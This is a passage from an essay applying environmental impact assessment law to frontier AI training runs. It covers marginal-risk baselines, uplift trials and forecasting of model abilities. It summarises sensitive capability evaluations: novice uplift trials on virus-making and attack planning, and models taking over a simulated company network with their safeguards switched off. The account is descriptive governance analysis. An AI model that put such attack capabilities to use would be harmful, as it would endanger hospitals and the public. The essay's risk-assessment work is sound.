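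The baseline can be a projected trend. If the success rate with other models keeps rising by half a point a month, it will reach 22% about eight months after the new model's release. Against this baseline, the new model brings that ability forward by about eight months. A vaccine maker or a hospital can then work out what it would have done with that time.

But the trend consists of other training runs. If five developers each treat the progress of the other four as a trend, each can report a small uplift, and nobody's assessment will account for the total rise. A projection is also easier to manipulate than a measurement, since the developer chooses which past models to base it on.

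### Five small steps

Marginal risk has another problem that appears only across several successive models. Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds less than 5 percentage points to what people can do with earlier models. If a novice's success rate starts at 10% and each of five successive models adds 4 points, the regulator approves all five and the success rate rises to 30%.

| Model | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain since the start |
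|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

Every model passes, and the success rate triples. The regulator would have refused a single model that did the same thing in one step.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this error in 1995 and called it shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so they measured losses against stocks that were already depleted. The same error occurs in impact assessment when a paper mill expands every few years and each application uses the river's condition after the last expansion as its baseline. The usual remedy is to assess cumulative impacts, which under the United Nations agreement on the high seas include those of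 "known past and present and reasonably foreseeable activities".

An assessment against a fixed baseline would catch the problem at the second model, which is 8 points above the starting level. A developer could fairly object that refusing the third model would prevent only 4 points of harm, because people already have the second one and its 18%. The objection holds if the second model has open weights. If it runs only on its developer's computers, the regulator could still restrict it, so the 18% is partly a policy choice. Treating that 18% as a fixed existing condition gives existing models a protection that a leaking pipe would not get.

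It seems best to apply both tests. A rule that allowed at most 5 points over available models and at most 10 over a fixed reference would pass the first two models in the table and stop the third. Setting the limits would still require judgement. The Finnish Environment Institute's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention* (2003) notes that neighbouring countries commonly differ over what makes an impact significant, so two governments could accept every number in the table and still disagree about the limits.

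### What the trials compared

The percentages so far are invented. Researchers get real ones from uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI blocked. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

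That looks like no uplift, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed some. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further through the steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result on computer-based tasks. Their 57 novices worked on difficult biology questions and programming problems from eight test sets, spending up to 13 hours on the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using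 them, so people with more practice could probably get more help from them.

The two results are compatible, since advice can improve a written answer much more easily than it can improve manual skill. Both trials used the internet without AI as their baseline, so they measure something like the 12 points in the example and leave the 6 unknown. The models they tested are also more than a year old, and a control group today should have roughly the same AI access as the people who had AI in 2025.

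Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights also gave their control group a search engine and no model. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which experts graded without knowing who had used the model. The researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. Some participants planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another, and the researchers used these revisions to measure how much the model improves an existing plan. But no group revised without the model, so part of any improvement could come from having a second day to think.

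Some evaluations do use current models as the baseline. Reflection AI ran a small uplift trial comparing Beam with Kimi K3, another current model, to judge marginal risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, compares OpenAI's latest model with earlier ones on biology tests. It finds mixed changes, with no "distinct step change", but also finds the model highly capable. Reporting only the comparison might lead readers to conclude that there was little to worry about, while reporting only the capability might lead them to conclude that it was new with this model.

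Marginal comparisons also need larger trials, because the differences to be detected are smaller. An experimenter needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 22% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 16% to 22% takes about 670. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would miss the 12-point difference nearly half the time and the 6-point difference about five times in six. "No significant difference from existing models" is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, unless the trial was very large.

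### Before the example run starts

The baseline has to be measured because even experts estimate it poorly. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the people without AI would complete the core tasks, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12.0%. Only 6.6% did. Yet far more people than expected grew cells successfully, a skill many had thought a novice could learn only from a teacher.

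The baseline chapter for the example run would need at least the following entries.

| Subject | What to measure before training |
|---|---|
| Available models | Scores on the tests the new model will later take; open-weight models with their refusals removed, closed models as customers get them |
| Attackers | Success rates for novices, people with some training and experts, with and without current models |
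| Defences | Time that hospitals and other likely targets take to install patches; share of dangerous orders that DNA suppliers catch |
| Institutions | Time to detect an outbreak or a break-in, and time to recover |
| Fixed reference | Success rates without any AI, kept for comparison with every later model |
| Trend | Change in each of these over the past year, with the method of projection fixed in advance |

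The best design for the human trials would have three groups, one without AI, one with current models and one with the new model. A single trial would then give both the 12 points and the 6. The developer can run the first two groups before training, but the third has to wait until the model exists, and a comparison with people tested months earlier is less reliable than a simultaneous one. The example run also allows only four weeks for tests, while the laboratory trial took eight. Computer-based tasks would fit more easily. For laboratory work, the developer would have to start with a checkpoint from partway through post-training, which might well be weaker than the finished model.

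The chapter also needs an expiry date, because the available models can change during a training run. If the example run had begun on 12 July 2026, its tests would have ended on 17 November, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. On 7 August, when the example run would have been less than halfway through pretraining, OpenAI first concluded that an Astra model might have critical hacking ability. A description of the available models that was accurate in July would therefore have been wrong about hacking by the time of release. The developer should repeat the measurements of models and defences just before release and publish the old figures beside the new ones, so that readers can see how much the baseline has changed.

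## Predicting the effects of a model before it is trained

The Espoo Convention requires an environmental impact assessment to describe an activity's potential impacts and their significance, and separately to give the methods, assumptions and data behind the prediction. To predict which fields Fantasia's barrage will flood, an engineer only has to calculate how high the water will stand and check a map for fields below that height.

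Assessing a training run requires a longer chain of predictions. The developer has to predict the model's loss, meaning its average penalty on text it hasn't seen, from the planned compute and data. It then has to use the loss to predict what the model will be able to do, then how people will use those abilities and how the model will behave when it works alone, and finally how much harm will follow. A formula can predict the loss fairly well, but the predictions at the end of the chain are mostly informed guesswork.

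### From compute and data to loss

Small training runs are cheap. Researchers can therefore train many of them, fit a curve to the losses, and extend the curve to a run they haven't paid for yet. They call such a curve a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which drew on more than 400 models. It bears the name of the model they built to test it, Chinchilla:

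L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word comes next in a text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Both shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow.

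The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For the example run, with 4×10^11 active parameters and 4.2×10^13 tokens,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(4×10^11)^0.34 + 410.7/(4.2×10^13)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.063 ≈ 1.80.

For a run with a tenth of the compute, N and D are each divided by √10. The two penalties rise to 0.068 and 0.087, and the loss is about 1.85.

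Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published graph, fitted the formula again and got different constants. The 2022 paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters a good deal when D is in the trillions. Its fitting program had also stopped before it found the best fit, as one of the original authors confirmed.

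| Constants | E | Size penalty, example run | Data penalty, example run | Loss, example run | Loss, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 1.69 | 0.046 | 0.063 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 2024, re-estimated | 1.82 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 1.88 | 1.92 |

Correcting the constants changes the forecast for the example run by 0.08, more than a tenfold increase in compute does in either row. A developer should therefore fit the formula to its own small runs, on its own data, and include the fit in the assessment.

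The general approach has proved more reliable than the constants. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the main conclusions hold despite sizable errors in the parameter counts. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute between the small runs and the target widens. The example run has about 170 times the compute of Chinchilla itself, so the 1.80 figure only illustrates the method.

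### From loss to abilities

A model with a loss of 1.80 typically gives the correct next token a probability of 16.5%, compared with 15.7% for a model with a loss of 1.85. A reader cannot tell from those probabilities which of the models can break into a hospital's computers.

One reason is that loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in ten thousand comes from writing about how to exploit software flaws, and the penalty on those tokens falls from 4 in the smaller model to 2 in the larger one. The probability given to the correct token would rise from about 2% to about 14%, a big improvement, but the overall loss would fall by only 0.0002, less than a two-hundredth of the gap between the two runs. The gap would be the same if the larger model had instead improved at recipes.

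Long tasks add another problem, because modest gains in reliability at each step multiply and can look like a new ability. If a break-in takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all 50 8% of the time. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes the break-in 36% of the time.

Researchers have tried to forecast task scores from small models, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, went up and down, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The sudden jumps should worry an assessor most, because nothing in the small models' scores predicts them. The trend could also depend on seemingly minor details.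 Scores on one test of common sense rose steadily in one group's experiments and fluctuated in another's, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text.

That evidence comes from only two projects, and other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple curve in training compute, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of relevant text in the prompt to the formula, and its fits generalized to models spanning a thousandfold range of compute. This addition would be useful in an assessment because an attacker who has a good manual will presumably include it in the prompt.

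The small runs can't be too small, though. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) held out the results of its most expensive model and predicted them from cheaper ones. On the benchmark it studied, the forecasts were useful only if they drew on models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For the example run, that means trial runs of 10^24 FLOP or more. A developer could run several of these, each occupying all 50,000 chips for at least about 14 hours.

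The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the test. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks, and the errors were larger on tasks where scores varied more between checkpoints late in training. A regulator should ask for forecasts on tests with steadier scores, because a wrong forecast there is harder to blame on chance.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes perhaps the most promising recent method. It gives the model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model and records, among other things, how highly the model ranks each token of that solution. The model doesn't have to solve the task itself, and one that can't yet find the crucial step may still rank it highly. When these measurements were used to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult tests, the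 correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. The measurements also predicted accuracy late in a training run from early checkpoints, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of other methods.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network on the public records of earlier training runs to predict the rest of a new run's performance curve. Its error was 44% lower than that of a standard type of scaling law, on average over 66 tasks. Both results only compare a method with its rivals, so the remaining errors could still be large.

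Patel's method is also difficult to apply to dangerous abilities. Expert solutions to hacking exercises are easy to find, but no sensible assessor would write down a complete expert solution for making a virus.

Post-training makes prediction harder, because most of these forecasts start from pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute can differ widely after post-training. The example run uses 3×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and the Chinchilla formula has no term for that compute.

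### From abilities to uses and harm

The Espoo Convention requires an assessment of impacts, which even a perfect forecast of test scores would not provide. The assessor would still have to predict, without any scaling laws, who will use the model, which tools they will use with it, and how often the safeguards will stop them. The assessor would also have to predict, again without scaling laws, what the model will do unasked on long tasks, which depends heavily on post-training and on situations that the tests may not include.

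Forecasters have done reasonably well on ordinary use. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that most expected AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Criminal use and catastrophes are harder to forecast, because criminals don't report their use in surveys and a catastrophe that has never happened has no past frequency to extrapolate from.

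The errors also multiply along the chain. Suppose an assessor predicts ten additional successful attacks a year. The estimate of the model's ability could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the number of attempts by a factor of 3, and the effect of defences by a factor of 5. If the three errors are independent, the combined estimate could easily be off by a factor of 7, giving a range from one or two attacks to about seventy. Improving the ability forecast from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2 would hardly narrow that range. Research on scaling laws, some of it good, addresses the ability forecast, which contributes the least uncertainty of the three.

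A forecast accurate to within a factor of 1.5 is not enough if the model might suddenly go from never succeeding at a task to always succeeding. For such abilities, the assessor would do better to treat likelihood and consequences separately. The report could give a probability that the model will be able to break into a well-defended network, and then describe what would follow if it could. Readers could then judge the significance of the harm without first agreeing on how likely the ability is.

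### How forecasts have turned out

Most people who forecast AI progress have underestimated it. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September of that year. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. These forecasts were bolder than most. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

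Todd attributes the misses partly to a speed-up in progress in 2024. Nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. An assessor who extrapolates from past models also has to decide how much weight to give the recent trend.

Some forecasts have instead overestimated the pace of progress, including *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and they revised that to about 75% in July. All these forecasters were predicting the progress of a whole field, and most had no access to developers' internal results. A developer who knows its own data and methods should do better on a single run.

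Test builders have also been surprised. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the models had to break into, and its chief executive "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

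The models started with access to the network but no passwords to its central accounts. They had to take over the administrator's account in the research department, and nobody had planted a weakness. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 43 hours and $429 of computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15 hours and $168.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no staff watching for intruders. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest patches, and a misconfigured router let the models reach inner systems more easily than AISI had intended. The network was also much smaller and tidier than a real company's. So the result doesn't show that Astra could do the same to a bank with a security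 team. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative, and a forecaster with only Sol's results would have had only zeros to extrapolate from.

Other tests of the same two models show a less dramatic change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy hacking challenges rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on hard ones rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any in the hardest group. Someone following those scores would have seen steady improvement and could at least have imagined the Zero Energy result. An assessment should therefore forecast partial progress on many smaller tasks as well as success on the large one.

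Predictions in ordinary environmental impact assessments are often vague or inaccurate. In 1987 the political scientist Paul Culhane reported on 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements. Fewer than 30% of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast. Few forecasts were plainly wrong either, partly because many were too vague to be proved wrong. Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian assessments covered only testable numerical predictions and put their average accuracy at 44%. The average was 33% where the actual impact was worse than predicted.

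Buckley's score is a ratio of the predicted and actual figures, so 44% roughly means being wrong by a factor of a little over two. On the same scale, Todd's forecasts would get 34% for FrontierMath and 43% for LiveCodeBench Pro. The comparison is rough because the things being predicted are very different, and Todd was a better forecaster than most. Still, if poor accuracy alone were a reason to exempt AI from impact assessment, it would also be a reason to stop assessing mines. A better argument for exempting AI is that mistakes about a mine are easier to correct. If a mine pollutes a stream more than its owner predicted, water sampling will detect the pollution, and the owner can build another settling pond.

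### The breeder reactor case

Courts have considered the objection that a project's future effects are too uncertain to assess. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission was developing the fast breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The Commission was willing to write an impact statement for each plant, but not for the whole research programme, whose effects lay decades ahead and depended on whether the technology worked. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information sued, and in 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the programme needed its own statement.

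Judge Skelly Wright wrote that "reasonable forecasting and speculation" are implicit in the National Environmental Policy Act, and that an agency may not avoid its duties by calling every discussion of future effects a "crystal ball inquiry". The Commission had already forecast the programme's economic benefits, which showed that some forecasting was possible. The court also worried that waiting would make the eventual assessment pointless, because money already spent on a technology becomes a reason to use it.

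The court considered four questions in deciding when a research programme needs a statement: how likely the technology was to become commercially feasible and how soon, how much useful information about its effects already existed, how far continued development was closing off other options, and how severe the effects might be. For the example run, most of the answers favour an early assessment. The model should be usable within about four months, whereas breeder reactors were decades away. By the time anyone can test the finished model, the developer has spent most of the money and has a strong reason to release it. The severity of the effects is disputed, but few people would call a model with Astra's hacking abilities harmless. The case for early assessment is weakest on the question of available information, though a developer that can project sales for its investors would struggle to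 argue that the model's abilities are unknowable.

The case has limits as a precedent. The Act applies to federal agencies, so it would cover a private training run only if the run needed federal approval or money. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected a similar balancing test and held that the duty to write a statement arises when an agency makes an actual proposal. A planned run with a budget and a start date would probably count as a proposal if it needed a permit. A more serious obstacle is *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), in which the Court held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that might follow from the one under review. A developer could argue that a customer's use of the model to attack a hospital is a separate project.

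### Testing at checkpoints

Once training has begun, the developer can gradually replace predictions with measurements. If Patel's 18-fold range holds for a run of this size, a checkpoint saved after about three days would be enough to forecast the accuracy of the finished pretrained model. By day 19 the forecast only has to cover a threefold increase in compute, and by day 58 the developer can test the pretrained model itself.

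A checkpoint from the middle of a run needs preparation before it is tested. Training programs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end, which noticeably improves the model, so an unfinished checkpoint performs worse than a finished model trained with the same compute. It also hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The developer can correct for both by putting a copy through shortened versions of the closing phase and post-training, then testing that copy. This takes extra compute, which the project description should include.

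Tests during reinforcement learning matter most, because abilities can change quickly at that stage and the scaling laws are least informative about it. The developer could save a checkpoint every few days, run the hacking and biology tests on each one, and compare the scores with its predicted ranges. A score above the range would give anyone with the authority to stop the run a reason to do so.

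OpenAI delayed the release of Astra after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But a test can find an ability only once a model has it, and by then its weights could be stolen. Developers still need predictions for precautions that take months to prepare, such as building a secure data centre, even if tests are better for deciding about release.

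Testing a finished model still leaves some things unmeasured. Giving a model more computation per task often improves its results, and AISI found that the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Zorz notes that the Zero Energy runs also did not show how much better the models would do with improved tools or human guidance, or how much they would help a human attacker. AISI could measure some of these before release, with more time and money. Faults in the tests would add to the uncertainty.

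Before release, nobody can measure how many people will try to misuse the model, what tools customers will connect to it, or how quickly hospitals will respond. But the assessment can state its predictions about these precisely enough for later records to contradict them. Almost no outcome would contradict "Some increase in cyberattacks is possible", and the same was true of many of the forecasts Culhane audited. A prediction of "fewer than 20 successful attacks on hospitals with the model's help in its first year" could be shown to be wrong, as long as somebody counts the attacks.

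## The test for reasonable alternatives and the option of not training

A forecast of harm is hard to use without something to compare it with. Suppose the assessor predicts 20 successful attacks on hospitals in the new model's first year. The regulator would want to know whether a different run could serve the same customers with five attacks, and how many attacks there would be with no run. Fantasia's experts found the bypass channel because they looked for another design. A developer who doesn't want to find an alternative can fill this chapter with options that nobody would choose.

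### Options that somebody might choose

The Espoo Convention gives "locational or technological" alternatives as examples of reasonable alternatives. Moving a dam changes which valley it floods, but moving the example run to another data centre would produce the same trained model, even though its electricity, water and risk of theft would change. The EU's directive adds size and scale to the examples, which suit a training run better.

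An alternative also has to be feasible. American law requires only alternatives that are technically and economically feasible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025). A training method that has only worked on tiny models is not feasible for a run that starts next month, but one that costs 20% more probably is. A developer might list a run of 10^28 FLOP as an alternative to make its own plan look modest, but if it couldn't afford that run, the regulator would learn nothing from the comparison.

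The EU directive covers only alternatives that the developer has studied, which seems to favour developers who study none. In *Holohan* (2018), a case about a road in Kilkenny, the EU's Court of Justice at least required the developer to report the environmental effects of the main alternatives it had studied, including any it had rejected early. That rule would be useful for AI because developers train many small models before they settle on a design, so they often already have results for the alternatives.

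The study has to come before the developer commits to the run. IUCN's *Environmental Impact Assessment and Strategic Environmental Assessment, Part IV*, a conservation body's briefing for the governments negotiating the BBNJ Agreement, says that an EIA should examine alternatives "early enough in the planning that changes can be made". Otherwise a state is only announcing a decision it has already made. The example run would use 50,000 chips for about 75 days, or 90 million chip-hours. Leasing them would cost $225 million at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. Once the developer has signed the lease, any smaller run would leave chip time it has paid for unused.

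The draft that IUCN quotes also listed the no-action alternative, but states dropped those words before adopting the agreement. The final United Nations text requires "a description of the consideration of reasonable alternatives", and at the scoping stage it mentions alternatives "if any". A state could arguably comply by writing a paragraph saying it had considered other options. The Espoo Convention is stricter because the assessment must predict the impacts of the alternatives as well as the project.

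Another provision of the BBNJ Agreement partly makes up for this by letting a state authorise an activity only if the state has determined that it made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the activity can avoid significant harm. A state that never looked for a safer way to do the same thing would struggle to show it had made such efforts.

A developer can also cheat by holding its options to different standards. Mondaq's *Failure to Explain Selection of Project Alternative Violated NEPA and APA* describes a 2025 ruling on Willow, an oil project in Alaska. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the US government's land, had screened out greener options because they did not allow full development of the oil field, but then approved a version that did not allow it either. The court accepted the standard but held that BLM had broken the law by not explaining why its own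 choice could fall short of it. A developer might likewise reject a smaller run because its forecast score on programming tasks was below 80%, and then find that the large model scored 76%. The developer would need to explain why the large model could miss the standard, or reconsider the smaller run.

### How closely a court would check

American courts now leave most of these choices to the agency. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate because it did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts should defer to an agency on how deeply to study effects and feasible alternatives,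 as long as its choices "fall within a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if the statement is deficient, a court need not overturn the project's approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says that the Court "perhaps clarified, perhaps modified, or perhaps announced entirely new standards". A Cato Institute article, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, welcomes the decision as the end of an era for the National Environmental Policy Act, but notes that the Supreme Court had never upheld a challenge under the Act. According to Global ELR's *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026), courts have since used the decision to uphold narrower reviews. NAEP, an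 association of environmental professionals, reports that agencies had a 92% success rate in the 13 cases published after the ruling. Agencies also won most of their cases before the ruling, so these 13 cases are weak evidence of its effect.

An American court would probably defer to the regulator whether it compared the example run with only one or two other options or insisted on ten. The quality of the comparison would therefore depend mostly on the regulator, although the Willow ruling, issued two weeks after *Seven County*, suggests that an agency must still explain why it rejected an option.

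### What the run is for

A regulator has to know what a project is for before it can judge whether an alternative is reasonable. JD Supra's *National Environmental Policy Act* explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asks whether the statement of purpose was reasonable and then whether the range of alternatives was reasonable for that purpose. Every smaller run fails by definition if the purpose is to train the world's most capable model. But if the purpose is to give drug researchers better tools, the developer has to consider a model trained mostly on chemistry, better software for an existing model, and perhaps no new model at all.

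American courts have disagreed about how far an agency may adopt the applicant's purpose as its own. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), Toledo, Ohio, wanted to expand its airport so that a cargo airline could move its hub there. The Federal Aviation Administration compared the expansion only with doing nothing, and a residents' group wanted it to consider other airports. The appeals court in Washington sided with the agency on this point. Clarence Thomas, then a judge on that court, wrote that an agency should take into account the applicant's goals and what Congress had authorised. An airport in another city could not meet Toledo's goal of having the hub itself. Thomas also warned agencies against objectives so narrow that only one option could achieve them, though the purpose in this case seems to have been that narrow. One of the three judges dissented over the alternatives.

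*Simmons v. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997) reached the opposite result. The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to dam a creek to create a reservoir for itself and a neighbouring water district. The Army Corps defined the purpose as supplying both from a single source, so it considered only single sources. The appeals court in Chicago held that the Corps should have considered whether two separate sources would work. Otherwise, an agency could evade the law by contriving "a purpose so slender" that no competing alternative was left.

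The stated purpose of the example run is to produce a general assistant for office work, programming and research. A regulator that followed *Busey* would accept that the developer wants one general model, and might compare the run with a smaller general model and with no run. A regulator that followed *Simmons* would ask why one model has to do all three jobs. This matters because an office assistant doesn't need to be able to find security flaws. The developer might reply that training on several kinds of task makes a model better at each. That could be a good reason to reject separate models, and the developer could test the claim on small models with little compute.

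*Simmons* seems the better guide for AI. A developer usually aims, among other things, to stay ahead of its competitors, and a regulator that accepted this as the purpose could never find a safer alternative that met it. But a purpose can also be too broad. "To improve human health" would require comparing training a model with building clinics, which an AI company does not know how to do. A workable statement would specify the users, the tasks and the minimum performance they need, without specifying how the developer should provide it.

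A growth forecast in a statement of purpose can cause the same problem as a narrow purpose. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reports that a federal court in Alaska ruled against the Forest Service for building projected growth into its statement of purpose, which effectively decided the outcome in advance. A training run whose stated purpose was "to meet next year's demand for models twice as capable" would have the same fault. The forecast belongs in the no-action alternative, where readers can dispute it.

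### The argument that a rival will train it anyway

Since 2023, the National Environmental Policy Act has required the analysis of the no-action alternative to include any negative environmental effects of not going ahead. For a training run, it is usually more important to consider what other developers would do if the run did not go ahead.

Anthropic made perhaps the fullest version of the argument when it rewrote its policy on catastrophic risk in February 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide those safeguards. The commitment had always had an escape clause, which in the policy's second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards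 if another developer was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so whenever it thinks fit. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives a longer defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Put together, their argument has five premises:

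1. Other developers are close behind, so a comparable model will exist soon whether or not this developer trains one.
2. The others would not stop if this developer stopped.
3. Its pause would not move governments to act, because the evidence of danger is too ambiguous.
4. The developers who took the lead would have weaker safeguards.
5. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy.

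It follows that if one company paused alone, the world would be no safer and might be more dangerous. Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a clear lead. It also says it will delay such a model if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has yet to match. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

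The premise about ambiguous evidence is the best supported. In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. The results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that better models come out before the trials finish. Karnofsky adds that more than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. A company that stopped training on such evidence might be accused of raising a false alarm.

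Less evidence supports the claim about how rivals would react. Karnofsky thinks that some companies, which the post does not name, would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning", so the situation is not even a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint. Anthropic said that a world in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue "has not yet arisen", but is likely enough to prepare for.

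The claim that rivals would have weaker safeguards is the easiest to abuse, since every developer can make it about the others and they can't all be right. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasoning, partly because they doubted the company would ever have paused. They also think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and could have prompted collective action, which would count in favour of pausing even if a rival trained the same model.

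### Coal that somebody else would dig

Mining companies make a similar argument, which courts have been testing for years. In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), the federal appeals court in Denver considered four leases in Wyoming covering about two billion tons of coal. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had concluded that refusing the leases would make no difference to carbon dioxide emissions, because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. The court called this assumption of "perfect substitution" irrational, because taking so much coal off the market would raise its price and power stations would then burn less. BLM also had no hard data for its claim. The court sent the analysis back to BLM but left the leases in place.

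The economics behind the ruling fits in one formula. If one producer withdraws a small part of the supply, the share that others replace is roughly

s = e_S / (e_S + e_D).

When the price rises by 1%, other producers increase output by e_S percent and buyers cut their purchases by e_D percent. With e_S = 1.8 and e_D = 0.2, s is 0.9. It reaches 1 only if buyers ignore the price or other producers can expand without limit at the same cost.

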